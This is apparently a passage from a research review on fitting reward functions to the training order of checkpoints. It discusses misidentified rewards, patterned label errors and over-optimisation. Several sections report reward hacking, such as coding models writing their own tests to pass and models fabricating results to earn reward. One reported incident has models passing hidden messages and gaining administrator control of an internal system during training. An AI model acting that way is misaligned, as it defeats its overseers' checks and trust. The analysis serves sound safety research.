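HalfCheetah was an exception because the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. With the full set, it gave the expert a score of 816 and the newly trained policy only 191, so the weak policy there was a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues say the learned reward was accurate because the true reward is simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX with time-based labels also had its clearest successes on HalfCheetah, so those results may be weak evidence about tasks in which success depends on several things at once.

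### What made it worse

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all of these irrelevant inputs drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

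Larger reward networks didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which, like the STARC distances, ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the recordings (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

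A simulated labeller that followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, nearly all of them pairs with similar returns. Test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect labeller, but the policies were far worse, which is the most worrying result for inferred orderings. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Adding more comparisons with the same share of errors made the policies even worse.

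This is hard to reconcile with T-REX, which tolerated random swaps in about 15% of pairs on Hopper. Irrelevant inputs may explain part of the difference, since errors and irrelevant inputs did much more damage together in these tests. A few wrong labels on close pairs can make the network rely on an input unrelated to the task.

Skipping pairs can also lead to a bad reward, even when every label given is correct. When the simulated labeller skipped every pair in which both rollouts were bad, test accuracy again matched or beat the perfect labeller's, but the policies were again far worse. Noise-based and time-based orderings have an advantage here because they rank bad rollouts against each other with no extra effort.

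Some failures came from missing information. Tien and colleagues removed the inputs describing the food from the feeding task, though the food still affected the labels. Success with the learned reward dropped to 4%, from 97% in a comparison run that included those inputs. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only learning the reward required the missing information. The same problem could arise when someone ranks video recordings of a robot whose training reward used sensors that the video doesn't capture.

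Itch scratching failed even with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and every relevant input. Scratching means touching the right place, moving between touches and not pressing too hard, and the network never learned that combination. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input directly indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

### Attempts to repair the reward

The policies failed by leaving the recorded behaviour, but penalising them for leaving it made them worse. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded states and actions from those of a policy trained on the learned reward, and used its output to estimate how far a policy had strayed. They subtracted this estimate from the reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10. The classifier stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy could exploit its score as well as the learned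 reward.

They also tried collecting new labels. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten rollouts from the latest policy, used the true reward to label comparisons among them and with the older rollouts, and updated both the learned reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. This is surprising because the new labels covered the behaviour that had exploited the learned reward, and in Bayesian REX, adding one rollout of each misjudged Breakout policy had been enough to correct the estimates. But each round updated the networks only briefly, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary, so it is weak evidence against relabeling in general.

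*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied robots that generate many candidate plans and choose among them with a learned reward. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the rewards were right on 75% to 97% of held-out labels. With human labels, the robot opened a drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy that supplied the starting plans opened it in 10 of 10. A more careful penalty can prevent the worst outcomes.

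The remedy limits how far the planner may move from the clone, based on how much the reward's errors vary across candidate plans. This variation is estimated from 100 ranked pairs of plans. On two tasks, the robot then kept 86% to 94% of the clone's return, which is much better than never opening the drawer but still worse than copying. Training order can't be used to rank those 100 pairs because the plans don't come from any checkpoint.

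### Noise, checkpoints and missing bad examples

On Reacher, Tien and colleagues also compared rewards fitted to rollouts from noisy versions of the expert with rewards fitted to rollouts from successive checkpoints of a training run, as in T-REX. The noisy rollouts led to equal or better policies. The comparison covers only one task, and it tests the choice of rollouts, not whether checkpoint age or noise level gives better labels. Still, it suggests that switching from noise to checkpoints won't fix misidentification.

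The mix of good and bad rollouts matters too. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a HalfCheetah reward while an agent was training on it, then froze the reward and trained new agents from scratch. With the number of comparisons fixed, they varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of labeling, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. More practice improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the rollouts showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward then gave new agents little guidance on how to get from bad running to good.

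This is a reason to keep even clumsy early checkpoints in a time-based ordering. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need data on bad behaviour, found a related problem in three existing models. The models still predicted high rewards for videos of real robot failures because they gave too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompany success.

McKinney and colleagues did find one simple improvement. In a small grid with two rooms, some new agents trained on rewards from a single network earned almost zero return. Averaging five networks, as T-REX does, prevented this. The networks tended to assign mistakenly high rewards to different unvisited states, so the average contained fewer extreme values.

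### A glass of water

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks in which a misleading feature is easy to recognise. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. A competent agent stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success in the recordings. A reward for calm water therefore ranks those recordings well, but an agent trained on it can get a high reward by stopping anywhere.

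The recordings came from three snapshots of one training run: an almost random policy, an intermediate one and an expert. At most 10% of the rollouts had low returns, to imitate real collections in which failures are rare. The data therefore resemble what a time-based ordering would use, but the labels are simulated human preferences.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), selects the rollout to query by estimating which answer would most reduce the reward network's uncertainty. It then finds that rollout's place in a sorted chain with a few comparisons. In a chain of 30, about five well-chosen comparisons are enough to place a new rollout, which also determines its order relative to all the others.

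On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7, using the same number of questions. The gain came from fewer complete failures. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times, a difference that could easily be chance (reported p = 0.082). Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 labeled pairs to become equally consistent, ten times as many as IMPEC started with.

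Training order already supplies half of this remedy, since checkpoints form a chain. In the 25-run test, a version of IMPEC that kept the chain but picked rollouts at random failed four times. Ranking everything may help a little, but it doesn't remove the confusion between calm water and reaching the goal when the two occur together in every good rollout.

Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a labeller might add that one rollout is better because the robot picks up the large box. Training on such explanations considerably reduced the confusion, but rankings based on checkpoint numbers don't include them.

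### Errors that follow a pattern

Nearly all the labels so far have been right. Inferred orderings also contain mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern, as with the delivery robot that scrapes the door frame. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of its recordings differ only in the scraping, and 10% of all the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about ten of those 100 labels favour scraping, and the network still learns to penalise it. If the wrong labels are exactly those 100, the network learns to reward scraping.

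Testing on held-out labels from the same source makes the harmful case look better. When the label errors are random, nobody can predict them, so accuracy can't get much above 90%, but a reward that favours scraping can reach 100%.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random label errors with errors that depend on behaviour, at the same rates of 10% to 40%. The behaviour-dependent errors fell on pairs of similar rollouts, pairs with very different motor forces, or pairs about which the current reward model was least certain. They trained agents with RIME, which discards or reverses labels that strongly contradict its reward model's predictions.

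On three simulated walking and running tasks, eight kinds of patterned error gave a lower average return than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. In one of the worst cases, HalfCheetah with 40% errors, the return was 309 with random errors and 2 with errors on the least certain pairs. But many of the differences are small next to the variation between runs. In one of the 20 cases at the 10% rate, the return was 568 with patterned errors and 575 with random errors, with standard deviations of 168 and 270.

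Some patterned errors did less harm than random ones. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, at a 40% error rate, the return was 2,907 with errors tied to how far the arm's tip had moved and 1,238 with random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that an obvious pattern makes errors easier to filter out.

The filter also seems to account for much of the overall result. On a hammering task with 30% errors, RIME scored 2,391 with random errors and between 814 and 1,477 with patterned ones. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 437 with random errors and between 592 and 1,584 with patterned ones, so random errors harmed it most. T-REX and D-REX also lack such a filter, so the extra harm from patterned errors may be smaller for them than the RIME results suggest.

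Errors between nearly identical rollouts can be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model labeled pictures of a pole balancing on a cart, it got 46% of pairs wrong, mostly where the pole's angles were almost the same. The agent still scored −201, against −2,237 with random errors at that rate. Neighbouring checkpoints probably produce this mild kind of error. (A larger labelling model with 7% errors did worse than random errors, −158 against −22, but from a single run.)

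If we know which pairs are likely to be ranked wrongly, we can leave them out. Li and colleagues did this with pairs of similar rollouts and beat RIME at every error rate, though their method assumes we know the error pattern, which we often don't. With training order we usually do, and D-REX already uses this knowledge when it discards pairs with close noise levels.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

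The errors that Li and colleagues injected reverse the true label whichever way it points, so they don't consistently favour one behaviour. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of consistent errors. They trained language models on sums with long decimals, using an automatic checker to reward correct answers, and deliberately introduced faults into the checker. The experiment has no preference labels, but it isolates how a consistent fault in a reward affects a policy.

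Random faults mostly slowed learning down. A consistent fault that rejected good answers did the same, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Consistently accepting bad answers was much more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports that one model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

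Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour that accompanies each word. Answers that open with "Certainly" mostly do the sum properly. Answers that mention Python tend to include code followed by a made-up result, so rewarding the word also rewards making up results. The starting error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse final accuracy, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

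Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. They also describe a Llama model that collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

If the same holds for rewards learned from training order, the likely effect of a fault depends on the behaviour that accompanies it. A bad habit that grew while an agent was getting better is like "Certainly" in that it accompanies competent behaviour, so a new policy would probably pick up the habit and stop improving too early. That could be harder to notice than a collapse, because the policy might still outperform the demonstrator.

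## Records of training runs: when later versions are worse

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults in their checker, but ordinary training runs have no planted faults, so how well time-based ordering works there depends on how often later versions are better. A run that peaks and then declines is a more serious problem than uneven progress, which mostly puts neighbouring checkpoints in the wrong order.

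A training run might produce ten checkpoints, where the true quality of the first seven rises from 1 to 7 in steps of 1 and the last three have 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The eighth is worse than one earlier checkpoint, the ninth is worse than three, and the tenth is worse than five. Ordering the checkpoints by time therefore gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, or 20%.

That is not far above the 15% of wrong pairs that T-REX tolerated on Hopper, but those errors came from random swaps. Here, all nine errors involve a checkpoint after the peak, and all six labels among the last four checkpoints are wrong. A learned reward is supposed to extrapolate beyond the best recorded behaviour, but these labels train it to favour later, worse behaviour.

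Suppose the answers also got slightly longer at every checkpoint. A reward for length would match all 45 labels, while a reward for true quality would match only 36. The length reward would therefore have the lower loss, and it would also score better on held-out pairs from the same run. Reward misidentification can happen even when every label is right, but here the incorrect labels make the wrong reward fit better. Dropping the last three checkpoints would leave 21 correct pairs, but somebody would have to know where quality peaked.

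### Two judges of the same stories

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this kind of peak as reward model over-optimisation. As a policy trains on a proxy reward, its proxy score keeps rising, but its score under an independent reference rises and then falls.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found the same pattern in language models that write short stories (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). In one run, a 4-billion-parameter writer produced two stories for each prompt, a judge of the same size picked the better one, and the writer trained on that choice with DPO. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict.

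The independent reference, Gold, was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of held-out pairs. The smaller judge was trained on Gold's choices and matched them on more than 80% of pairs.

Raychev and colleagues had both judges compare stories from different stages of training, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Between step 320 and step 460, the writer's rating rose from 1,808.3 to 1,971.5 under the judge used to train it, but fell from 802.8 to 501.5 under Gold.

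The two scales have different zero points, so only the changes are meaningful. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gold would therefore prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-301.3/400}} \approx 0.85,$$

while the training judge would prefer the later story about 72% of the time. A time-based label would side with the training judge.

Raychev and colleagues don't take the fall in Gold's ratings to mean that people would find the later stories worse. Gold learned from stories that people wrote, and it may be unreliable on the unusual stories of a heavily optimised model. In another run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when Gold's ratings peaked, which a person reading several of them would probably have disliked. The ratings also fluctuate. The writer in the first run lost 76 points between steps 450 and 460, so the size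 of its overall decline is uncertain, although a fall of 301 points is probably too large to be only noise.

Runs with larger writers peaked earlier. With the same kind of 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of about 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter writer around step 130. Raychev and colleagues rated 47 versions, one every ten steps. If the largest writer's quality had fallen steadily from step 130, time-based ordering would have been wrong on at least 561 of 1,081 pairs, or 52%.

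Most runs declined less than that. Across eight combinations of writer and judge size, the average loss from peak to end was 130 points with judges that wrote out their reasoning and 60 points with judges that gave only a verdict. Some of this loss is due to noise, because the highest of 47 ratings will usually be above the last one even if quality never falls.

The judges' checkpoints were another exception to the rule that later versions are better. One judge matched Gold on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 steps of training and on 82.3% after 300, but the writer trained with the step-250 checkpoint was better by Gold's ratings.

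### Cheating that grows with training

With stories, it is hard to say for certain that a later version is worse, but cheating on programming problems is easier to identify. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded such cheating step by step in 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models. In most runs, the prompt mentioned but didn't show a function that would test the solution, so a model could write its own version. The model earned full reward for passing either the real tests or its own.

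Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. Hacking tended to start earlier when models made more attempts per problem and when training began with easy problems. Choosing the order of the problems with a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average.

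The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 24%. An engineer who wants to discard the checkpoints after the onset can therefore get only a rough cut-off from earlier runs. After the onset, most of the newest rollouts are cheats, so a reward fitted to their order may well learn to favor cheating.

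*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares stages of training instead of steps. Models were trained in an environment with exploitable tests, then evaluated on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The cheating rewarded in that environment spread to HumanEval. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after it had learned to imitate example solutions, and reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

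Both studies deliberately gave their models something to exploit, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary runs go wrong. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Even with these loopholes available, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Whether models learn to exploit a loophole during reinforcement learning seems to depend heavily on the model and the setting.

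Other runs went wrong without a planted loophole. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that learned to predict which of two research ideas would work better. As training approached 24,000 steps, the model's responses became extremely long and its reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

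The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, because the model had stopped reasoning and kept only what it needed for the reward. That is debatable, because if the predictions were still as good, the shorter answers would be better for anyone who wanted only the prediction and worse for anyone who wanted the reasons. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, and a time-based label would rank the nine-token answers highest.

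*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repetition in creative writing before and after reinforcement learning. An existing method that scores answers against written criteria raised a Qwen3 model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58 and led to stray symbols in the middle of stories. Starting from the same model, the paper's own method lowered the score to 7.52. A later version could therefore be more or less repetitive than the starting model, depending on the reward.

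Similar problems have appeared in the largest companies' training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects these reports for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI. In one, OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned these creatures excessively. A time-based label would have treated the newer answers, which mentioned goblins more often, as better.

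In a more serious case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access and fixed the flaws but continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. If anyone had ranked later rollouts from those two months above earlier ones, the labels would have favoured the models that were better at getting into the system.

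Comparisons between finished models are less consistent. Rogero cites two studies that found more cheating in more capable models, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third study found less cheating in more capable models. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. A company can still make a later model cheat less, but we can't tell from its release date whether the company succeeded.

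### Versions that people compared directly

In other cases, people preferred the later version. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 800 steps on a reward that combined detailed criteria, an overall score and automatic checks of explicit instructions. Three people then compared 150 pairs of answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

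By majority vote, annotators preferred the later answer in 76 pairs and the earlier one in 13, and the other 61 were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the later answer 85% of the time. The test was small and the annotators were non-experts recruited internally, but the margin is large. A majority of four AI judges also chose the later answer more often, in 95 pairs compared with 20 for the earlier one.

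Time-based ordering would also have labeled the later answer as better in the 61 ties. If those later answers are consistently longer, for example, a reward model can learn only a preference for length from these pairs, because people saw no difference in quality.

This comparison also covers only the start and end of training. In the ten-checkpoint example, the last checkpoint is well past the peak but would still pass the same test easily, because its quality is 4.5 and the first checkpoint's is 1. The result also depended on the reward. When Weng and colleagues instead trained the same starting model with an existing reward model, its writing score rose from 50.4 to 58.7, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 57.1 to 56.1.

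The longest record comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, annotators chatted with the characters and compared each new version's replies with the previous version's. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time.

Labelling every reply from the new version as better would therefore have been barely more accurate than tossing a coin. But the small gains added up. Against GPT-4o, the third version won 37.4% of comparisons and the seventh won 46.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the seventh version would beat the third about 59% of the time, so although it is clearly better on average, it would still write the worse reply in about two out of five pairs.

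Quality would therefore only weakly predict labels based on version number. A habit that appears in 80% of the new version's replies and 20% of the old version's would predict them much better, so the reward would rely on the habit.

After the launch, Nie and colleagues gave randomly chosen users either a new version of the model or the current one for a week. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. Among people who used the product at all, the eleventh version raised the amount of use by 18.2%. The twelfth lowered it by 2.9%, while the share of people who used the product hardly changed.

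On conversations from users, the reward model scored the failed twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation of the reward model. As with the story writers, the version with the highest proxy score was not the best, but here the evidence against it came from people's behaviour.

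More engagement doesn't necessarily mean better replies, since people can spend more time on something they think less of. A more important limitation for time-based ordering is that Meta collected new human judgments throughout, tested its candidates and chose which ones to release. Because people checked each round, seven successes out of eight is probably too optimistic an estimate for successive checkpoints that nobody has examined.

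The order was most reliable for a fault that annotators were specifically looking for. The table shows how often the characters broke their instructions.

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions broken (%) | 26.6 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

Ranking these seven versions by number gets 20 of the 21 pairs right, with only the fourth and fifth in the wrong order. But the seventh version was worse at mathematics and programming than the Llama model from which Meta had started. It scored 50.5% on a mathematics test and 66.6% on a programming test, while the Llama model scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

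### Drift without a better or worse direction

Some changes during training make a model neither better nor worse. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models pick up opinions. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built training sets in which one group's majority answer made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples.

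Every model first learned to imitate these answers. Some then trained with DPO, some with GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), and some with both, in either order. On reworded versions of the questions in the training data, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, a model would typically give that answer more than 70% of the time. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

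The order of the stages also mattered. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly. Two final checkpoints trained on the same data with the same three methods can therefore differ noticeably in the opinions their outputs contain.

Later stages did not reliably remove an opinion once a model had learned it. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from almost complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. A second round of imitation on roughly balanced data brought every version back to about equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on balanced data changed them little, and in some sequences with GRPO, no mixture of examples could restore balance. A bias from early in training may therefore remain in the last checkpoint.

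Because the researchers introduced the imbalance themselves, their results describe how drift behaves once it begins, and say little about how common it is. Still, preference data with more opinions from one group than another is easy to imagine, and a time-based ordering would count the resulting shift as progress. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the Democratic answer to a question 50% of the time and a later one gives it 80% of the time. Training on the log ratio between them, with the scale factor $\lambda$ set to 1.5, gives a target of

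$$\frac{4 \times 4^{0.5}}{1 + 4 \times 4^{0.5}} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 89\%.$$

The new model would be more partisan than either checkpoint, though nobody had said that the Democratic answer was better.

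## Repeated rounds: how unchecked errors persist and which checks catch them

The earlier checkpoint gives the Democratic answer with odds of 1 to 1, the later one 4 to 1 and the new 89% model 8 to 1. If another round used the 4 to 1 model as the earlier checkpoint and the 8 to 1 model as the later one, $\lambda = 1.5$ would give about 11 to 1, or 92%. Each round moves the log-odds half as far as the one before, so the drift levels off at 16 to 1, or 94%. With $\lambda = 2$, every round moves them equally far, so the drift never levels off.

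### How a habit becomes a goal

The loop is much the same with a fitted reward. A training run changes an agent's behaviour, and an engineer ranks the run's checkpoints by age. The reward fitted to that ranking gives positive weight to whatever increased during the run. A new policy trains on this reward, and its checkpoints supply the next ranking.

Suppose a coding agent has two features, the quality of its solutions and its use of an exploit, such as code that recognises the visible tests. The true reward is quality minus exploit. In round one, ordinary training raises quality by 6 points and the exploit by 3. The later checkpoint's true reward is 3 points higher, so the time-based label is right.

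If we fit a weighted sum of the two features to that label, starting with both weights at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the difference between the checkpoints to the weights. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 6 to 3, and the exploit earns reward even though the label was correct.

What happens next depends on how hard each feature is to raise. Suppose training raises each feature in proportion to its weight divided by its difficulty, the exploit is a quarter as hard to raise as quality, and together they rise 9 points per round.

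| Round | Rise in quality | Rise in exploit | Change in true reward | Weights fitted afterwards (quality : exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 1 : 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | −7 | 1 : 8 |

From round two onwards the labels are wrong, yet the fitted reward ranks every pair as labelled. Pooling the labels from every round would slow the exploit's growth, but none of the pooled labels rank less of the exploit as better, so its weight would stay positive. If the exploit were instead four times as hard to increase as quality, round two would raise quality by 8 and the exploit by 1, and the exploit would soon stop growing but would not shrink.

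No known experiment has tested this argument directly by repeating the loop with time-based labels and measuring true performance after each round. The available evidence comes from similar loops, mostly ones in which a model judges its own answers.

### What happened over several rounds

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with three rounds of self-labelled DPO. In one version, the model was prompted to act as a judge and score its own answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but the average length of its answers also rose, from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-corrected win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round and then fell to 24.01%, a decline hidden by the raw win rate, which improved in every round.

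Another version is closer to time-based ordering because it labelled pairs by DPO's implicit reward instead of using a judge. This reward is higher for answers that earlier training made more likely. On a weaker Mistral model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.66% to 14.15% over three rounds, while answers got 46% longer. With the prompted judge, the same kind of model stayed at about 10.7%. So a loop that amplifies its own past changes can improve a model for a few rounds, at least when the model starts out weak.

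*CREAM* (2024) also found plain self-rewarding disappointing at this size. A version that encourages consistent rewards from round to round kept improving, but training with an outside reward model gave the best results overall.

Longer runs of such loops can collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. At its peak, accuracy on separate competition problems was about double the original model's. On two of three training sets, this method did as well as training on the correct answers. On the harder DAPO set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for matching its most common answer jumped. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

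The researchers expect this collapse when agreeing is easier to learn than solving, the same condition as in the two-feature example. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented it for three passes through the data, even when they picked the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed, without using the correct answers.

### Why a bad policy is hard to rescue

An exploit can persist in the policy as well as in the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, they collected new labels on the latest policy's answers and fitted a new reward. The gap between the learned reward's scores and the larger model's scores narrowed, and policies did best when the researchers kept the labels from all rounds. Most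 of the gains came in the first three rounds.

Those results came from restarting the policy from its original copy every round. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average reference score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Fresh labels didn't fix the problem, just as they hadn't for Tien and colleagues' simulated robots. A time-based loop would have no independent labels, so restarting would remove the exploit from the policy but leave it in the reward.

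*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a small language model rewarded for agreeing with itself on multiple-choice questions. At some strengths, a bonus for varied answers kept a model whose answers still varied from collapsing but did not restore one that had already collapsed. This is a reason to check for collapse early.

### A hundred pairs from the end of the run

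The most direct check is to have people compare some pairs without knowing which rollout came later, then count how often they agree with the assumed order. If the true rate of agreement is $p$, the 95% margin of error for $n$ pairs is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points at $p = 0.5$ and 7.8 at $p = 0.8$. Halving the margin takes 400 pairs. At $1 to $10 per label, 100 pairs cost $100 to $1,000.

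Whether human checks catch labelling errors depends heavily on which pairs people see. In the earlier example of ten checkpoints that peak at the seventh, time-based ordering is right on 80% of all pairs, so a random sample would look reassuring. Only about 13 of 100 random pairs would compare two of the last four checkpoints, where every label is wrong. If all 100 pairs did, reliable labellers would reject nearly every label.

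Labellers make mistakes, which lowers their measured agreement with the training order. If they are right 80% of the time and the order is right 90% of the time, they will agree with it on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of pairs. Sampling can also miss rare faults. If 2% of late rollouts contain an exploit, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and labellers may not recognise the exploit when they see it.

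Shafayat and colleagues provide the best evidence that a small labelled sample can help. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. At that point, performance on the other test sets was also close to its best. With one answer per problem, the sample's margin of error is about 7 points, so it could reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Preferences between essays would be even noisier than these accuracy measurements.

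### Dropping the late pairs

Once an engineer has used a reference score to find the peak, they can discard every pair that includes a later checkpoint. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, the advantage of training the judge disappeared late in the run. The story writer described earlier, whose judge was specially trained, had fallen to a reference rating of 501 by the end, while a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at the same step.

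Neither of these studies refitted a reward after removing the late pairs, so the benefit for time-based ordering is only inferred. The two-feature example also suggests that removing them may not be enough. True reward peaks after round one, and dropping everything later leaves only correct labels, but the reward function fitted to those labels still rewards the exploit.

Another option is to stop updating whatever supplies the labels. Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's most common answers once and trained on them throughout. Training was much more stable and accuracy was about as good. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that separating the reward from the current policy reduces collapse.

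### Comparing two orderings

An engineer could also fit one reward to checkpoint age and another to noise levels, and trust only the pairs where the two rewards agree. There is no known test of this, but Zhou and colleagues tested a similar idea. Their prompted judge and the implicit reward initially disagreed on about half of all pairs. Zhou's team trained the two to agree, and used a pair for DPO only when both ranked the same answer higher. Over three rounds, the stronger model's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.06% to 35.02%. On a separate benchmark, the labels that both sources agreed on were more accurate than the labels from either source alone.

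They also had to subtract a penalty for length, because both sources tended to favour long answers. Agreement can't reveal an error that two sources share, and time-based and noise-based orderings are likely to share many. An exploit that takes skill will grow as the agent learns and fade as noise disrupts the agent's actions, so both orderings will reward it. Pairs on which the two orderings disagree are more informative and would be good ones to send to human labellers.

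### A program that checks the work

A program that can check behaviour can also decide what enters training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained one model both to write small Python programs and to predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished with the same output both times. With the filter, prediction accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the only reward was for agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one that checked predictions against the program's real output. Programs with unpredictable output had filled the training data, and the model could learn nothing from the correct answers to those.

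Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than the reward, but their other experiment makes this less clear. It used a simple artificial language in which a program's output never varies. Without filtering, accuracy stayed near its starting 53% when the reward was based on checked answers, but fell to 38% or 18% when it was based on agreement.

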